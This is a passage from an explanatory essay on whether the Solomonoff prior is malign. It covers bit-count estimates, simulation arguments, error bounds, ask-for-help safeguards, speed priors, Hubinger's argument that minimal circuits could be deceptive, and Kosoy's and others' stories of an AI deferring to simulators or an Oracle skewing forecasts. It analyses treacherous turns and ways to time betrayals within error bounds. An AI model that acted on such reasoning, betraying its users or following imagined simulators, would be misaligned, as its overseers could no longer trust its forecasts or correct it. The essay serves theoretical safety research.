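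On these estimates, the honest program is 66 bits shorter and has about 74 billion billion times the agents' weight. But the ranges are very wide. The five low figures for the agents add up to 47 bits and the five high figures to 277, while the range for the honest program is 18 to 100 bits. The agents' total could therefore be anywhere from 53 bits shorter than the honest program to 259 bits longer. Cohen gave each range a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach after another hour's thought, so the ranges don't measure how far the estimates might be from the truth.

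The last two requirements for the agents add up to 20 bits, which means that about one civilization in a million both copies the data and betrays the user. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low but not indefensible, and saw no reason to count the two decisions separately. Cohen had separated them because he expected that most civilizations trying to control their output would be doing so to survive. They might believe that someone was running their universe only because its output matched real data, and that a false prediction would end it. He assigned 5 bits to the betrayal, which means that 31 out of 32 such civilizations would never betray the user.

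The largest item was 40 bits for guessing how to control the output. Christiano asked whether it meant the simplest output channel that an advanced civilization could control with modest resources. Cohen said the civilization had to succeed in controlling it, but he lowered the estimate to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60, when the question was phrased that way. This reduced the agents' total to 81 bits and the honest program's lead to 51, so rewording one question changed the ratio of weights by a factor of about 33,000.

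Christiano's main reply would change the total much more. Cohen's honest program scans many possible worlds for important predictions. A program could also scan many worlds for a pattern that agents could build on purpose, and read its output from that pattern. This would replace the first three requirements, which accounted for 76 bits in the original estimates. Christiano thought the agents' pattern would almost certainly be easier to specify than an important prediction, because they could build whatever was easiest to find. If the pattern almost never occurred by accident, the program could also skip most of the fourth requirement.

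Cohen agreed that this would save the agents a lot, but he pointed out that the program would also need a way to turn a physical pattern into digits and a way to choose between conflicting patterns. His first impression was that the two kinds of scan were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

Suppose each scan takes 30 bits. The agents then need 50 bits in total, including Cohen's 20 for their two decisions, so the honest program leads by 20 bits, or about a million to 1. If the agents skip the fourth requirement, the honest program's lead falls to 5 bits, or 32 to 1. If the agents' pattern is then 10 bits easier to find than an important prediction, the agents lead by 32 to 1. So Cohen's figures, adjusted for a reply he partly accepted, no longer determine which side has more weight.

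### Simulating the whole planet

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a version of the argument in which the agents don't have to guess an output rule. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes his breakdown of the program lengths. Suppose the agents' universe and ours have the same laws of physics. A program for the real Earth needs those laws, our universe's starting conditions, and a pointer to Earth. A program for a simulated Earth needs the same laws, the starting conditions of the agents' universe, and a pointer to one simulation. If the two sets of starting conditions are about equally long, and so are the two pointers, each simulation has about as much weight as the real Earth.

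Wei Dai imagines a trillion simulations, which would put the agents 40 bits ahead. Subtracting Cohen's 20 bits for the agents' decisions would still leave them 20 bits ahead. In Dai's scenario, each simulation is a full physical reconstruction of Earth, with hidden machines ready to interfere at a crucial moment. Any rule that finds a sensor on the real Earth should therefore also find its copy in a simulation.

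The argument's weak point is the pointer to the simulation, which could be long because the simulations may run very late in their universe's history. Wyeth, who had previously rejected Christiano's argument, reduces the question to whether the agents' physics takes more bits to specify than a pointer to our planet. The agents' hypothesis doesn't need most of the bits in that pointer, because the agents simulate only planets with decision-makers on them. He can't tell which takes more bits, but he doubts that the agents have a drastic advantage.

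### Acting with a probability of 1%

In Christiano's story, our descendants could save resources by trying to influence the universal prior with a probability of only 1%. This would reduce their weight by a factor of 100, or log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, which rounds to 7.

Cohen objected that sensible agents don't behave this way. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes wouldn't want a 1% chance of buying them at that price either. The expected price falls to $1, but the expected benefit also falls by a factor of 100.

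Christiano replied that influence over a prediction isn't proportional to weight. Suppose the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the intended program and no other program matters. They then have 99.9% of the total weight. If they act with a probability of one half, their lead falls to 500 to 1, but they still have 99.8% of the weight. This halves the resources they expect to use and loses them almost no influence. If they act with a probability of 1%, they are still 10 to 1 ahead, with 91% of the weight.

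This works only if the agents have far more weight than the intended program. If the intended program had 1,000 times the agents' weight, halving their weight would halve their influence too, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes would be right. Christiano also accepted that the calculation could fail if other agents were competing for the same prediction.

A large lead weakens the objection that few civilizations would bother to act. With a 400-bit lead, as in Christiano's camera illustration, the agents could act with a probability of only 2^(−390) and still outweigh the intended program by about 1,000 to 1. A critic would have to show that the probability is below about 2^(−400). If the lead were only 5 or 10 bits, ordinary reluctance to act would be enough to cancel it.

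### How far guessed lengths can go

A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* complained that verbal arguments of this kind make it hard to compare the number of universes full of agents among programs up to one length with the number of users of the prior among programs up to another. Cohen's table isn't enough to make this comparison, because it has figures for only one route to manipulation and the agents' weight is a sum over every route.

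The figures also depend on the universal machine. Cohen and Christiano were both thinking of simple Turing machines, but Xu took the shortest program he could find in any language. Both programs fit the data equally well until the agents start manipulating their predictions, so the standard reply that Neth mentions, that different versions of the prior converge with more data, doesn't help here.

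An exchange under Xu's essay suggests how accurate the estimates would need to be. A possible safeguard is for an AI to stop and ask for help when hypotheses with enough weight disagree. This fails if the agents hold so much of the weight that the honest hypothesis has less than a billionth, because the AI then overlooks it. For the safeguard to work, the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of the agents' program. Cohen's original range for just one requirement, guessing how to control the output, spanned 132 bits.

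Bit counts are more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Assuming that one civilization in a thousand would try to manipulate the prior, rather than one in a hundred, changes the estimate by about 3 bits. The estimate could change by hundreds of bits depending on whether a pattern built by agents is easier to specify than an important prediction, and no one has written a program for either. Christiano said in an earlier discussion that the whole argument depends on the constants, which most theorems about the universal prior ignore.

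## What theorems establish and leave open

One theorem about Solomonoff induction has explicit constants. It limits the predictor's total error over all time, and the limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the process that actually produces the data. Agents inside the prior can't cause more error than this, but Christiano's argument depends on how much damage they could do within the limit.

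### A budget for errors

Call the true process μ and the length of its shortest description K(μ). Before each new digit, the predictor gives some probability to a 1, and μ gives the correct probability. Square the difference between them, and add up these squares forever. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, derives a limit of K(μ) × ln 2 on the expected total when the squares for every possible symbol count. With only two symbols, the difference for a 0 is as large as the difference for a 1, so counting just one of them halves the limit:

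expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit on the expected total squared error is about 347 (1,000 × ln 2 / 2). Being certain of the wrong digit is an error of 1, so the expected number of such errors in an infinite sequence is at most about 347. The same limit would allow about 1,386 errors of 0.5, whose square is 0.25, or about 34,700 errors of 0.1.

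The proof uses the fact that the universal prior is a sum and μ is one of its terms. Suppose μ is a 1,000-bit program that prints digits deterministically. However long the true string gets, the prior gives it a probability of at least 2^(−1000). That probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each true digit in turn, so it can't halve more than 1,000 times. The predictor's total loss is therefore at most 1,000 bits. Giving a true digit a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to that total, and giving it 1/1,024 adds ten.

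The theorem assumes that a computer could simulate μ, which may involve chance. It limits only the expected total error, so the error in an unlucky run could exceed the limit. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) reports a stronger result for a related measure of error: the chance of exceeding the limit by 20 is below 1 in 22,000. Sterkenburg gives a version that holds for every string, whatever produced it. In this version, the predictor's total loss in bits exceeds that of any rival in its pool by at most −log₂ w, where w is the rival's starting weight. This still holds if the forecasts influence decisions that change the data.

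*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends earlier proofs that the predictor can fail to converge on certain strings that pass every computable test of randomness. Such failures have a total probability of zero and don't involve agents. They count against calling the method a perfect learner, but give little support to the claim that it is malign.

### A few errors at chosen moments

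Suppose the intended program is 1,000 bits long and the agents' program is 10 bits shorter. At the treacherous turn, the predictor gives the true digit a probability of about 1/1,025. This uses ten bits of the 1,000-bit budget and eliminates the agents' program. The budget therefore allows about a hundred betrayals, each by a different group of agents with a 10-bit lead. If each group had a 400-bit lead, as in Christiano's camera illustration, the budget would allow only two.

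The more completely agents dominate the prior, the fewer times they can betray the user. But one betrayal might be enough, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from coming at the worst possible time. A better choice of prior couldn't remove the problem, because Hutter shows that for most processes a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

The limit is reassuring when no single error matters much. Hutter compares the total loss of someone who bases decisions on the predictor with that of someone who knows μ and decides as well as possible. The square roots of the two totals differ by at most √(2 × K(μ) × ln 2), which is about 37 for a 1,000-bit process. If the informed person loses 1,000,000 in total, the predictor's user loses at most about 1,076,000, or 8% more.

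This result assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible outcome. Even if the informed person would lose nothing, the user's total losses can reach 1,386 units. That is $1,386 for someone making one-dollar bets, but if the worst outcome is the end of civilization, the theorem allows a total loss equivalent to 1,386 such catastrophes.

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, two readers disagreed about whether error bounds rule out agents in the prior. One proposed limiting Solomonoff induction to programs of a certain length and running time. The extra error of this predictor, compared with any efficient program in its pool, would still total no more than that program's length in bits. The other reader replied that a program with goals can also predict extremely well, stay far below this bound for as long as it likes, and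 save its errors for when they are useful. This reader suggested paying $400 for an explanation of how the bounds exclude such programs.

The first reader answered that the bound covers every error the predictor will ever make, not just the long-run average. That is correct, but the bound still easily allows a single malign prediction.

The second reader also pointed out that the theorem adds up errors only on digits the predictor gets to see, so no limit on total error covers forecasts that are never tested. Suppose a user asks what would happen under plan A and under plan B. Agents who want plan B falsely forecast a disaster under plan A, and the user chooses B. No data about plan A ever arrive, so the agents are never penalized for the false forecast.

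The budget does rule out some versions of the argument. Wei Dai suggested that simulators could stop each simulated Earth soon after interfering with it, then reuse the hardware for a fresh copy of the undisturbed Earth. The simulations' combined weight would then never fall, however long the real Earth went without interference. But a predictor that expects interference with a probability of one half, and sees none, uses up one bit of the budget each time. If the real Earth's program is 10,000 bits long, as interstice guessed for the intended program, this can happen at most 10,000 times. A predictor that expects interference with a probability of 1% could continue for about 690,000 uneventful decisions.

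Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting. Agents need moments with short descriptions, and the number of short descriptions is limited, so these moments become rarer over time. Wyeth adds that this happens slowly, and that fear of the simulators might affect a user's decisions for many years.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Asking for help when hypotheses disagree might prevent even the first betrayal. In 2021 Cohen and two co-authors proved guarantees for an imitator that works this way. It keeps a list of hypotheses about how a human demonstrator would act, and it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

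Suppose an honest hypothesis gives a harmful action 2% and a harmless one 98%, while a malign hypothesis gives them 90% and 10%. The imitator takes the harmful action 2% of the time, takes the harmless one 10% of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 88% of the time. The malign hypothesis can't raise the probability of the harmful action above 2%, however much weight it has. Cohen and his co-authors proved that events which would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge, and that the imitator asks less and less often.

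The protection depends on the honest hypothesis staying on the list. It might fail to predict some change in the demonstrator's life and lose much of its share of the weight to malign hypotheses that happened to predict it. If only malign hypotheses were left, they could agree on a false prediction, and the imitator would have no disagreement to detect. Probability theory limits this risk. The chance that the true hypothesis's share ever falls to a thousandth of its starting value is at most one in a thousand. Designers can therefore keep it on the list by including hypotheses with much smaller shares.

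That is practical if the honest hypothesis starts with a decent share of the weight. If it starts with 2^(−1000), the list has to include hypotheses with shares as small as about 2^(−1010), and the guaranteed limit on the number of questions becomes astronomically large. Whether the proof resolves the worry about betrayal in practice therefore depends on how far behind the agents the honest hypothesis starts, which the bit counts did not settle.

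### Agents that cannot compute the prior

Nostalgebraist, who asked in 2024 whether controlling the prior takes less computing power than using it, also objected that the agents can't compute the prior at all. The agents live in a universe that a Turing machine simulates, and no Turing machine can compute the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the exact prior. Yet Christiano and Xu both describe agents who search other universes for anyone who uses the prior.

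The users may have powers beyond those of any computer, in which case the agents can't simulate them. Or the users may rely on a computable substitute for the prior. The agents could simulate these users, but would then need to influence the substitute, and Christiano's argument is about their influence on the universal prior itself.

One of nostalgebraist's two reasons to doubt that agents could influence a substitute is delay. The agents simulate a user, whose predictor runs many programs, including the program for the agents' own universe. That inner copy eventually contains agents who simulate a user, and so on. Each level of simulation adds delay, because it also has to run irrelevant galaxies and programs. By the time the agents see the user read something from their universe, what the user read is in the agents' distant past, and they can no longer change it. They could guess that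 the user will read the same channel again, but deciding what to write there would be much harder, since they would need to forecast the user's world far beyond the point their simulation had reached.

The other reason is that people who need answers in a reasonable time would choose a predictor that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow. So the agents could influence a prior that they can't compute, but not the priors that they can compute.

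A comment on the post makes the second point more precise. Suppose a user approximates the prior by running many programs for a limited number of steps. The agents' program contributes exactly zero unless the limit is high enough for life to evolve in their universe and act. No computer we could build would run that many steps, so the program would contribute only for a user with vastly more computing power.

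One reply is that theorists often study ideal cases and adjust for the differences afterwards. The agents would try to approximate the prior as well as possible, and we can assume they would succeed well enough. They might not need to simulate anyone. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust, and what the other experts' weaknesses are, without building a model of the government to test those guesses.

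Nostalgebraist answered that an idealization is safe only if small departures from it have small effects. In fluid dynamics, small departures sometimes have large effects. For example, the thin layer of air next to a wing behaves differently from the rest of the air, and a model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is.

The exact prior would involve a single loop, because the agents reason about the same prior that contains them. With approximations there is a series of levels, in which the agents have an approximate prior containing approximate agents, who have a coarser approximation of their own. What happens at the top level depends on every level below it. An error of 1% per level could, in the worst case, add up to 100% after a hundred levels. Nostalgebraist did not claim to know whether the errors add up this way, only that the ideal version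 of the argument obscures the question.

The reply to this was an analogy with a chess program, which has to model an opponent who is modelling the program, and so on. The program can still play well if it treats the moves deepest in its search as random, because errors at that depth have little effect on its choice of the next move. This shows that nested approximations can be harmless, but whether they are harmless here depends on the details of a situation that nobody has modelled.

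### Oracles and messages

Theorists can make the loop exact with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will print a 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be right, but a 50–50 answer makes the program print a 1 half the time, which is consistent. Christiano worked on these oracles, and one commenter took this as a sign that he had seen the problem of self-reference.

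Another commenter doubted that agents could send a message through such a device. If the agents looked up what they were going to write and then wrote something else, the only consistent answer might be random noise. If they wrote whatever the oracle predicted, many messages would be consistent, and the theory doesn't determine which one the oracle would return.

The first commenter replied that this could still allow a message. If there are 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent, narrowing the choice to those two conveys 99 bits. Both sides eventually agreed that the dispute needs a proper mathematical model, which neither had.

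### What computable predictors keep

Nostalgebraist's objection also applies to the reassuring theorems. If the agents' influence on the universal prior doesn't automatically carry over to a computable predictor, the guarantees proved for the ideal predictor don't either.

Neth shows that the usual replies to two problems with Solomonoff induction conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by appealing to convergence, and the objection that the method is uncomputable by appealing to computable approximations. But by Putnam's argument, every computable approximation assigns probability zero to some sequence that a computer could generate. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart, which implies that at least one of the two must then assign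 a positive probability to their moving towards total disagreement when given the same data.

Unlike the ideal prior, its approximations are not reliable on every computable process. Sterkenburg also notes that forecasts are harder to approximate than the prior itself. The estimated weight of a string never falls with more computing, but a forecast depends on the ratio of two such weights, so it can rise or fall. After an hour of computing, the programs that print 0 next might have three times the weight of those that print 1, which gives a forecast of 75% for a 0. Then a slow program might print a 1 and add enough weight to reduce the forecast to 30%. The user can never tell whether more computing has made the forecast better or worse.

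The error budget carries over better because it needs only a weighted sum over a pool of hypotheses, and the pool can be small enough to compute with. The guarantee then covers only processes in the pool. *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution*, a 2025 post from the company Goodfire AI, works out the bound for programs with limited length, memory and running time. The predictor's total expected error, in bits, is at most that of any efficient program in the pool plus that program's length.

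The post also proves a bound for an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of a neural network's parameters. The bound depends on the share of settings that behave almost like a good predictor, instead of on program length. If one setting in 2^1000 is close enough, the learner's extra error is at most 1,000 bits, plus a small allowance for each data point because the match is only approximate. The bound doesn't require later data to resemble the training data, which is unusual for results about neural networks. But it applies to a learner that averages over all settings, whereas gradient descent produces a single setting. It also limits only the total error, so the learner could still make a few errors at chosen moments, as Hutter's bound also allows.

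### Penalizing slow programs

If agents gain influence over the prior because it ignores running time, an obvious remedy is to give slower programs less weight. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior that does this, called the speed prior. In a simple version, as with Levin complexity, each doubling of running time counts as one extra bit of program length.

This penalty adds only 20 bits for a universe that has to run a million times longer than ours before its inhabitants can interfere. That would outweigh the agents' advantage if it were 5 or 10 bits, but would make little difference if it were 400. A strict time limit is more effective, because it excludes any program that exceeds it, however short the program is.

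A reader of Wyeth's post pointed out that a strict limit would usually exclude our own universe too, because simulating physics in full takes an enormous amount of computation. The intended hypothesis would then have to be a shortcut that predicts the data without simulating the world that produces them. Scientists use such shortcuts all the time, and another reader, who had proposed the limit, was happy with a predictor made of them. The first reader worried that the shortcut found by a search through all fast programs might be a better learning algorithm, with its own prior and possibly its own goals.

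The proposer doubted this because running one program inside another is almost never the shortest way to write the inner program. The critic answered that a moderately complicated world can take more bits to describe than a learner that infers that world from data. If so, limiting running time would exclude slow universes full of agents but might not exclude fast learners.

### When the fastest program runs a search

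Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) addresses a question Christiano had left open, whether the fastest way to solve a problem could ever involve deception. Hubinger wrote the post as part of research at OpenAI, with Christiano as his mentor. He replaces "fastest program" with "minimal circuit", the smallest arrangement of simple logical operations that performs a task well enough. He calls a circuit deceptive if it behaves well in general but on some input pursues aims its designers didn't intend.

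An honest program should be faster than a deceptive one, because it doesn't have to check whether it is still in training or can now safely misbehave. This was a reason to hope that the answer was no.

Hubinger's argument against this hope begins with a large set of tasks, each with its own data, such as "classify this picture, given these labelled examples". For a handful of tasks, the smallest circuit is probably a table of answers. As the number of tasks grows, the table grows, but a learning algorithm stays the same size. Eventually, a circuit that searches for a model that fits the examples and then runs that model is smaller than the table.

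The pressure for speed applies to the whole circuit, not separately to the model it finds. Suppose the circuit could find an inefficient model in one minute and run it in one second, or find an efficient model in ten minutes and run it in a tenth of a second. If it uses the model only once, finding and running the inefficient one is much faster overall. A quick search may well return whichever model is simplest to find, and Christiano's original argument gives reasons to worry about the aims of simple, powerful programs. If the search for even one task finds a model with its own aims, the circuit will run that model.

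The last step combines the set of tasks into a single task. Hubinger represents each task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The combined task begins by picking one of the original tasks at random, and the agent stays in that task. A circuit's average score on the set therefore equals its score on the combined task. So the smallest circuit for the set is also the smallest circuit for the combined task, and if it is deceptive on one of the original tasks, it is deceptive on the combined one.

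Only this last step is a proof. Hubinger assumes that for some set of tasks the smallest circuit runs a search, and that on at least one of them the search finds a deceptive model. A commenter noticed that the proof doesn't need the circuit to be searching and uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other property too. The proof establishes that two open questions are equivalent: whether the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, and whether the smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive. Hubinger accepted that the proof was more general than he had presented it, and said he had discussed search to make the assumptions plausible.

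The strongest objection is to the assumption about search. A critic argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier directly, but that this limitation doesn't apply to the smallest circuit, which is by definition the best circuit that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. If a search always ended in the same model, a circuit that just contained the model would be smaller. Hubinger replied with the task of minimizing any convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are infinitely many such functions, so no table could hold all the answers, and he would be surprised if anything were faster than a step-by-step search. The critic agreed about the table but still expected the best circuit to combine very good direct methods and do little general-purpose search.

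Circuit size also differs from running time, since looking up an answer in a giant table may be quick, but the table needs an enormous circuit. Hubinger made this distinction when defending the argument against the objection about tables. Because of this difference, his result about small circuits doesn't transfer directly to a prior that penalizes only running time.

Hubinger concluded that penalizing computation can't be a complete solution, though it might be part of one. It lacks a way to make a circuit that searches for models search for minimal ones, and he left open whether any training objective could do this. His argument also doesn't show that pressure for small circuits creates deception by itself, since the deception in his example comes from the circuit's own search, which isn't under that pressure.

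By 2022 his main doubt about the approach was that models trained under a strong enough penalty would perform too poorly to compete with models trained without one. According to *Distillation of “How Likely is Deceptive Alignment?”*, a summary of his later argument, such a penalty would work against deceptive models because they use more computation than honest ones.

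## Is believing in the simulators a mistake?

A predictor using the universal prior might be right to give a high probability to being in a simulation, although a penalty on computation treats the simulators' influence as a fault to remove. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI at the University of Waterloo, at first took a similar view. He saw the prior as a sound way to form beliefs, so if it gave serious weight to simulators who might interfere, he thought people should take them seriously too and not call their influence an attack.

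In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, posted in January 2025, Wyeth also expected the weight to be small. To him, the simulators seemed to make a hypothesis longer without explaining anything more. A user would have to guess when they would interfere and what they would change, and different simulators might push in different directions. He compared belief in them to belief in God, which he thought either fits any observation or makes claims that observations keep contradicting. Wei Dai replied to this post with his comparison of program lengths, and by April Wyeth had partly changed his mind.

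### Bridge rules

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth says he had missed that the universal prior gives no special weight to programs in which a machine is making the predictions, even though any machine that predicts our universe is part of it. The prior's hypotheses are programs that print data, and those data could equally come from the inside of a star. Under this prior, it is surprising that they come from a sensor on a robot. They would be less surprising if they were chosen by simulators who care only about decision-makers, so the simulators' program gains weight.

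Researchers call such a predictor Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a barrier between the reasoner and the world that only observations and actions can cross. A Cartesian hypothesis therefore needs a bridge rule, an extra description that links the world to what the observer sees. In Christiano's example, the bridge rule is the part of the intended program that locates the camera and reads it.

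In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy says that describing a camera pixel in terms of basic physics takes far more bits than describing an electron spin. Simulators who write the camera's data in electron spins, or whatever is equally basic in their universe, therefore need only a short bridge rule. This is the same as Christiano's saving on output channels, but described from the predictor's side.

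Kosoy's review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes the point with a story. A being wakes in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards call it "Holy One" and say they summoned it to repair a weakness in their cosmos. It wants to help whoever summoned it, and it soon understands their world well enough to do so. But nothing in that world's laws explains why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater.

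So the Holy One develops "metacosmology", a theory of which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to want. It finds that many of these civilizations would simulate its point of view so that it would conclude it was in a simulation. It decides that the simulators are its real summoners and starts serving them.

The Holy One never lists all possible programs. According to Kosoy, the danger requires only a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses stated directly in terms of the reasoner's own observations and actions, and enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology. She therefore rejects Xu's suggestion that the universal prior's odd notion of simplicity causes the danger, and she expects the same danger with priors that penalize slow programs and with neural networks. She also considers it unsafe to rely on a machine being too weak to work out metacosmology,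 because it would lose that protection as it improved.

The story presents the simulators' motives as a finding of metacosmology, a theory that does not exist. But it shows that the argument could hold without Turing machines if a reasoner could learn enough about other universes from inside its own.

### Would a human-like reasoner be convinced?

A commenter on the review found this failure strange by human standards. People learn what is good from many examples, so a person in the Holy One's position would come to care about the wizard standing there as well as about "my summoner". If the two conflicted, the person would usually choose the wizard over the abstract idea. The commenter was confident that no argument about other universes would give someone a reason to stab their family. A machine could have a stronger safeguard by refusing any plan that seemed good in some respects and awful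 in others until it found a better one or a supervisor clarified the goal.

Kosoy answered that people do override such feelings once they are convinced. Surgeons cut people open for their own good, and some believers have done terrible things because they expected gods to send them to heaven or hell. Someone highly confident that simulators would revive his whole family in heaven if he stabbed them, and send them to hell if he didn't, would have the same kind of reason. With the safeguard, a machine that stopped at every slight conflict would never act, but letting slight conflicts pass would bring back the problem that an honest hypothesis can have too little weight to be noticed.

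The commenter still couldn't imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument, because they would always have some doubt about whether it was the right thing to be thinking about. Kosoy attributed this to our ignorance of metacosmology. The doubt would be harder to maintain if the theory explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

The commenter then asked what would happen if Kosoy studied metacosmology for long enough. If she would come to agree with the simulators, perhaps the machine would be right to agree with them too, and if she wouldn't, a machine with priors like hers should also resist them.

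She answered that the argument's force depends on who is considering it. Simulators have a reason to copy the Holy One's point of view and much less reason to copy a milkmaid's. A person and a machine could therefore reason equally well and still reach different conclusions.

Kosoy also tentatively suggested how people might have escaped the problem. A Cartesian reasoner can learn to think as a physicalist, who describes the world without giving their own viewpoint a special place. This takes extra work, which might help explain why science developed so late and why people resisted the idea that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. A machine could learn to do the same, but the physicalist reasoner it developed inside itself might have different goals.

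So the commenter's confidence is weak evidence about a powerful machine. Humans are intelligent reasoners whom the simulators have not captured, but humans have never had a working metacosmology or much reason to think anyone was targeting them.

### Sharing the evidence but not the conclusion

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved, roughly, that people who start with the same prior and know each other's opinions can't disagree. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes the malign prior as a failure of this kind of agreement. An AI and its user see the same world, but the AI concludes that it is in a simulation and the user doesn't. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them because each Cartesian reasoner defines its prior from its own point of view.

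The AI could disagree with the user without having made an error. If simulators copied the AI's inputs far more often than the user's, the AI would have a reason the user lacked to suspect it was in a simulation. But the user would be unwise to act on a forecast tailored to the AI's situation.

Kosoy's remedy, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is a mathematical framework whose hypotheses describe which computations the universe runs, rather than what one observer sees. These hypotheses don't need bridge rules, so malign hypotheses lose their astronomical advantage, though they don't disappear. She conjectured, but had not proved, that different reasoners in the same universe would then reach the same conclusions.

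Christiano agreed that this removes one of the agents' advantages, but they would still gain from choosing important targets. He thought a solution would have to start from decisions. A user could choose actions by their effects on what the user values, using induction only to help make that choice. Malign hypotheses might dominate predictions of the user's experiences without dominating an assessment of what matters.

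Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one couldn't, and gave a hypothetical example. Suppose metacosmology showed that simulators like to run universes with exactly the value we observe for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Humans could check and accept this evidence for a simulation, and she thought an AI would then be entirely rational to reason about the simulators. On her view, the mistake is to believe in simulators merely because doing so shortens the description of one's own position.

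A related diagnosis is that the prior cannot represent a world that contains the prior itself. AIXI is the best possible agent for a large class of environments, but that class does not include AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI therefore does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) aims to state several such complaints precisely and prove them.

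John Wentworth, another reviewer of Xu's essay, concluded that malign agents are not a separate problem. Solomonoff induction's guarantees cover every world that a computer can generate. He thought they fail only when the world contains the predictor or reacts to its output, so a theory that handled such worlds properly would also remove the agents. Christiano replied that the agents need only recognize important decisions that will receive no feedback. He thought giving the predictor a reflective oracle would leave the problem unchanged. Wentworth accepted that feedback was closer to the core problem. The error budget supports Christiano, since it allows a few badly timed false predictions even in a world that a computer could generate.

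### Simulators without the universal prior

An argument about simulations in general reaches the same conclusion without the universal prior. Suppose a civilization has built a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest forecast. Aliens are demanding territory, and the civilization asks the Oracle how likely its president is to approve of the outcome ten years from now if it goes to war, and how likely if it gives in. On the ordinary evidence, it would win the war and be glad it had fought.

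But the Oracle reasons that a short simulation containing only an Oracle and its observations would take little computing power. There might be millions of simulated Oracles facing this choice for every real one. The most likely reason to run them is to influence real Oracles, and the Oracle guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens'. Such simulators would show the Oracle a satisfied president if the civilization gave in and a dissatisfied one if it fought. So the Oracle honestly forecasts that giving in will please the president.

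This version drops several disputed steps in Christiano's argument. The simulators can live in a universe like ours and gain influence by running more copies, so they don't have to evolve in a very simple universe, guess an output rule, or reason about a prior that no computer can calculate.

In exchange, the argument has to assume that many civilizations would spend resources on such simulations, that the Oracle could guess what they want, and that it should consider itself equally likely to be any of the Oracles, simulated or real. Even a defender of the argument had low confidence that most simulations of an Oracle would exist to influence real ones. Counting Oracles also doesn't work if the universe is infinite, because there would be infinitely many simulated and real ones. The Oracle would then need a rule for weighting them, which could be the universal prior.

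In the story, an AI and its users again disagree about where they are. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens could object that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle could answer that, in a simulation containing only itself, the farmer exists only as a few words it has heard.

The civilization was also wrong to ask for the probability of an observation when it wanted to know which choice was better. As an invented example, suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for each real one, choosing correctly in reality is worth a billion units, and pleasing the simulators is worth one. The chance of being real is then about one in a million, so going to war has an expected value of about 1,000, against about 1 for giving in. A decision-maker who weighed the stakes would choose war despite being almost certain of being in a simulation.

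An AI that knew its own goals could make this calculation itself, but an Oracle that only forecasts observations can't, so its users would have to ask what will happen if they are not in a simulation. They would then face the earlier difficulty of defining precisely which hypotheses count as simulations.

### Refusing to be influenced

A reader of Wyeth's April post thought the problem was more about decision theory than belief. If someone would never do what simulators wanted, the simulators would gain nothing by simulating that person and would be less likely to do so. Another reader objected that an agent must use its prior to recognize a situation before it can apply such a policy. To the agent, malign hypotheses look like ordinary beliefs. It might notice only that its model of the world had begun to predict disaster for nearly every action. The first reader acknowledged that nobody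 has a formal theory of the reasoning this kind of refusal requires.

Experience might correct the agent's beliefs, as Wyeth argued in reply to someone who feared that simulators would promise the agent rewards for obeying. If the rewards don't arrive, the agent has evidence against the simulators. Threats can stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether it would have been punished for disobeying.

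This fits a note that Wyeth later added to *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*. He now considers Christiano's argument plausible, but an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring. In a simpler example that involves no simulators, Jan Leike had already shown that AIXI with a badly chosen universal machine may take the same action forever because its prior makes every alternative look too risky to try.

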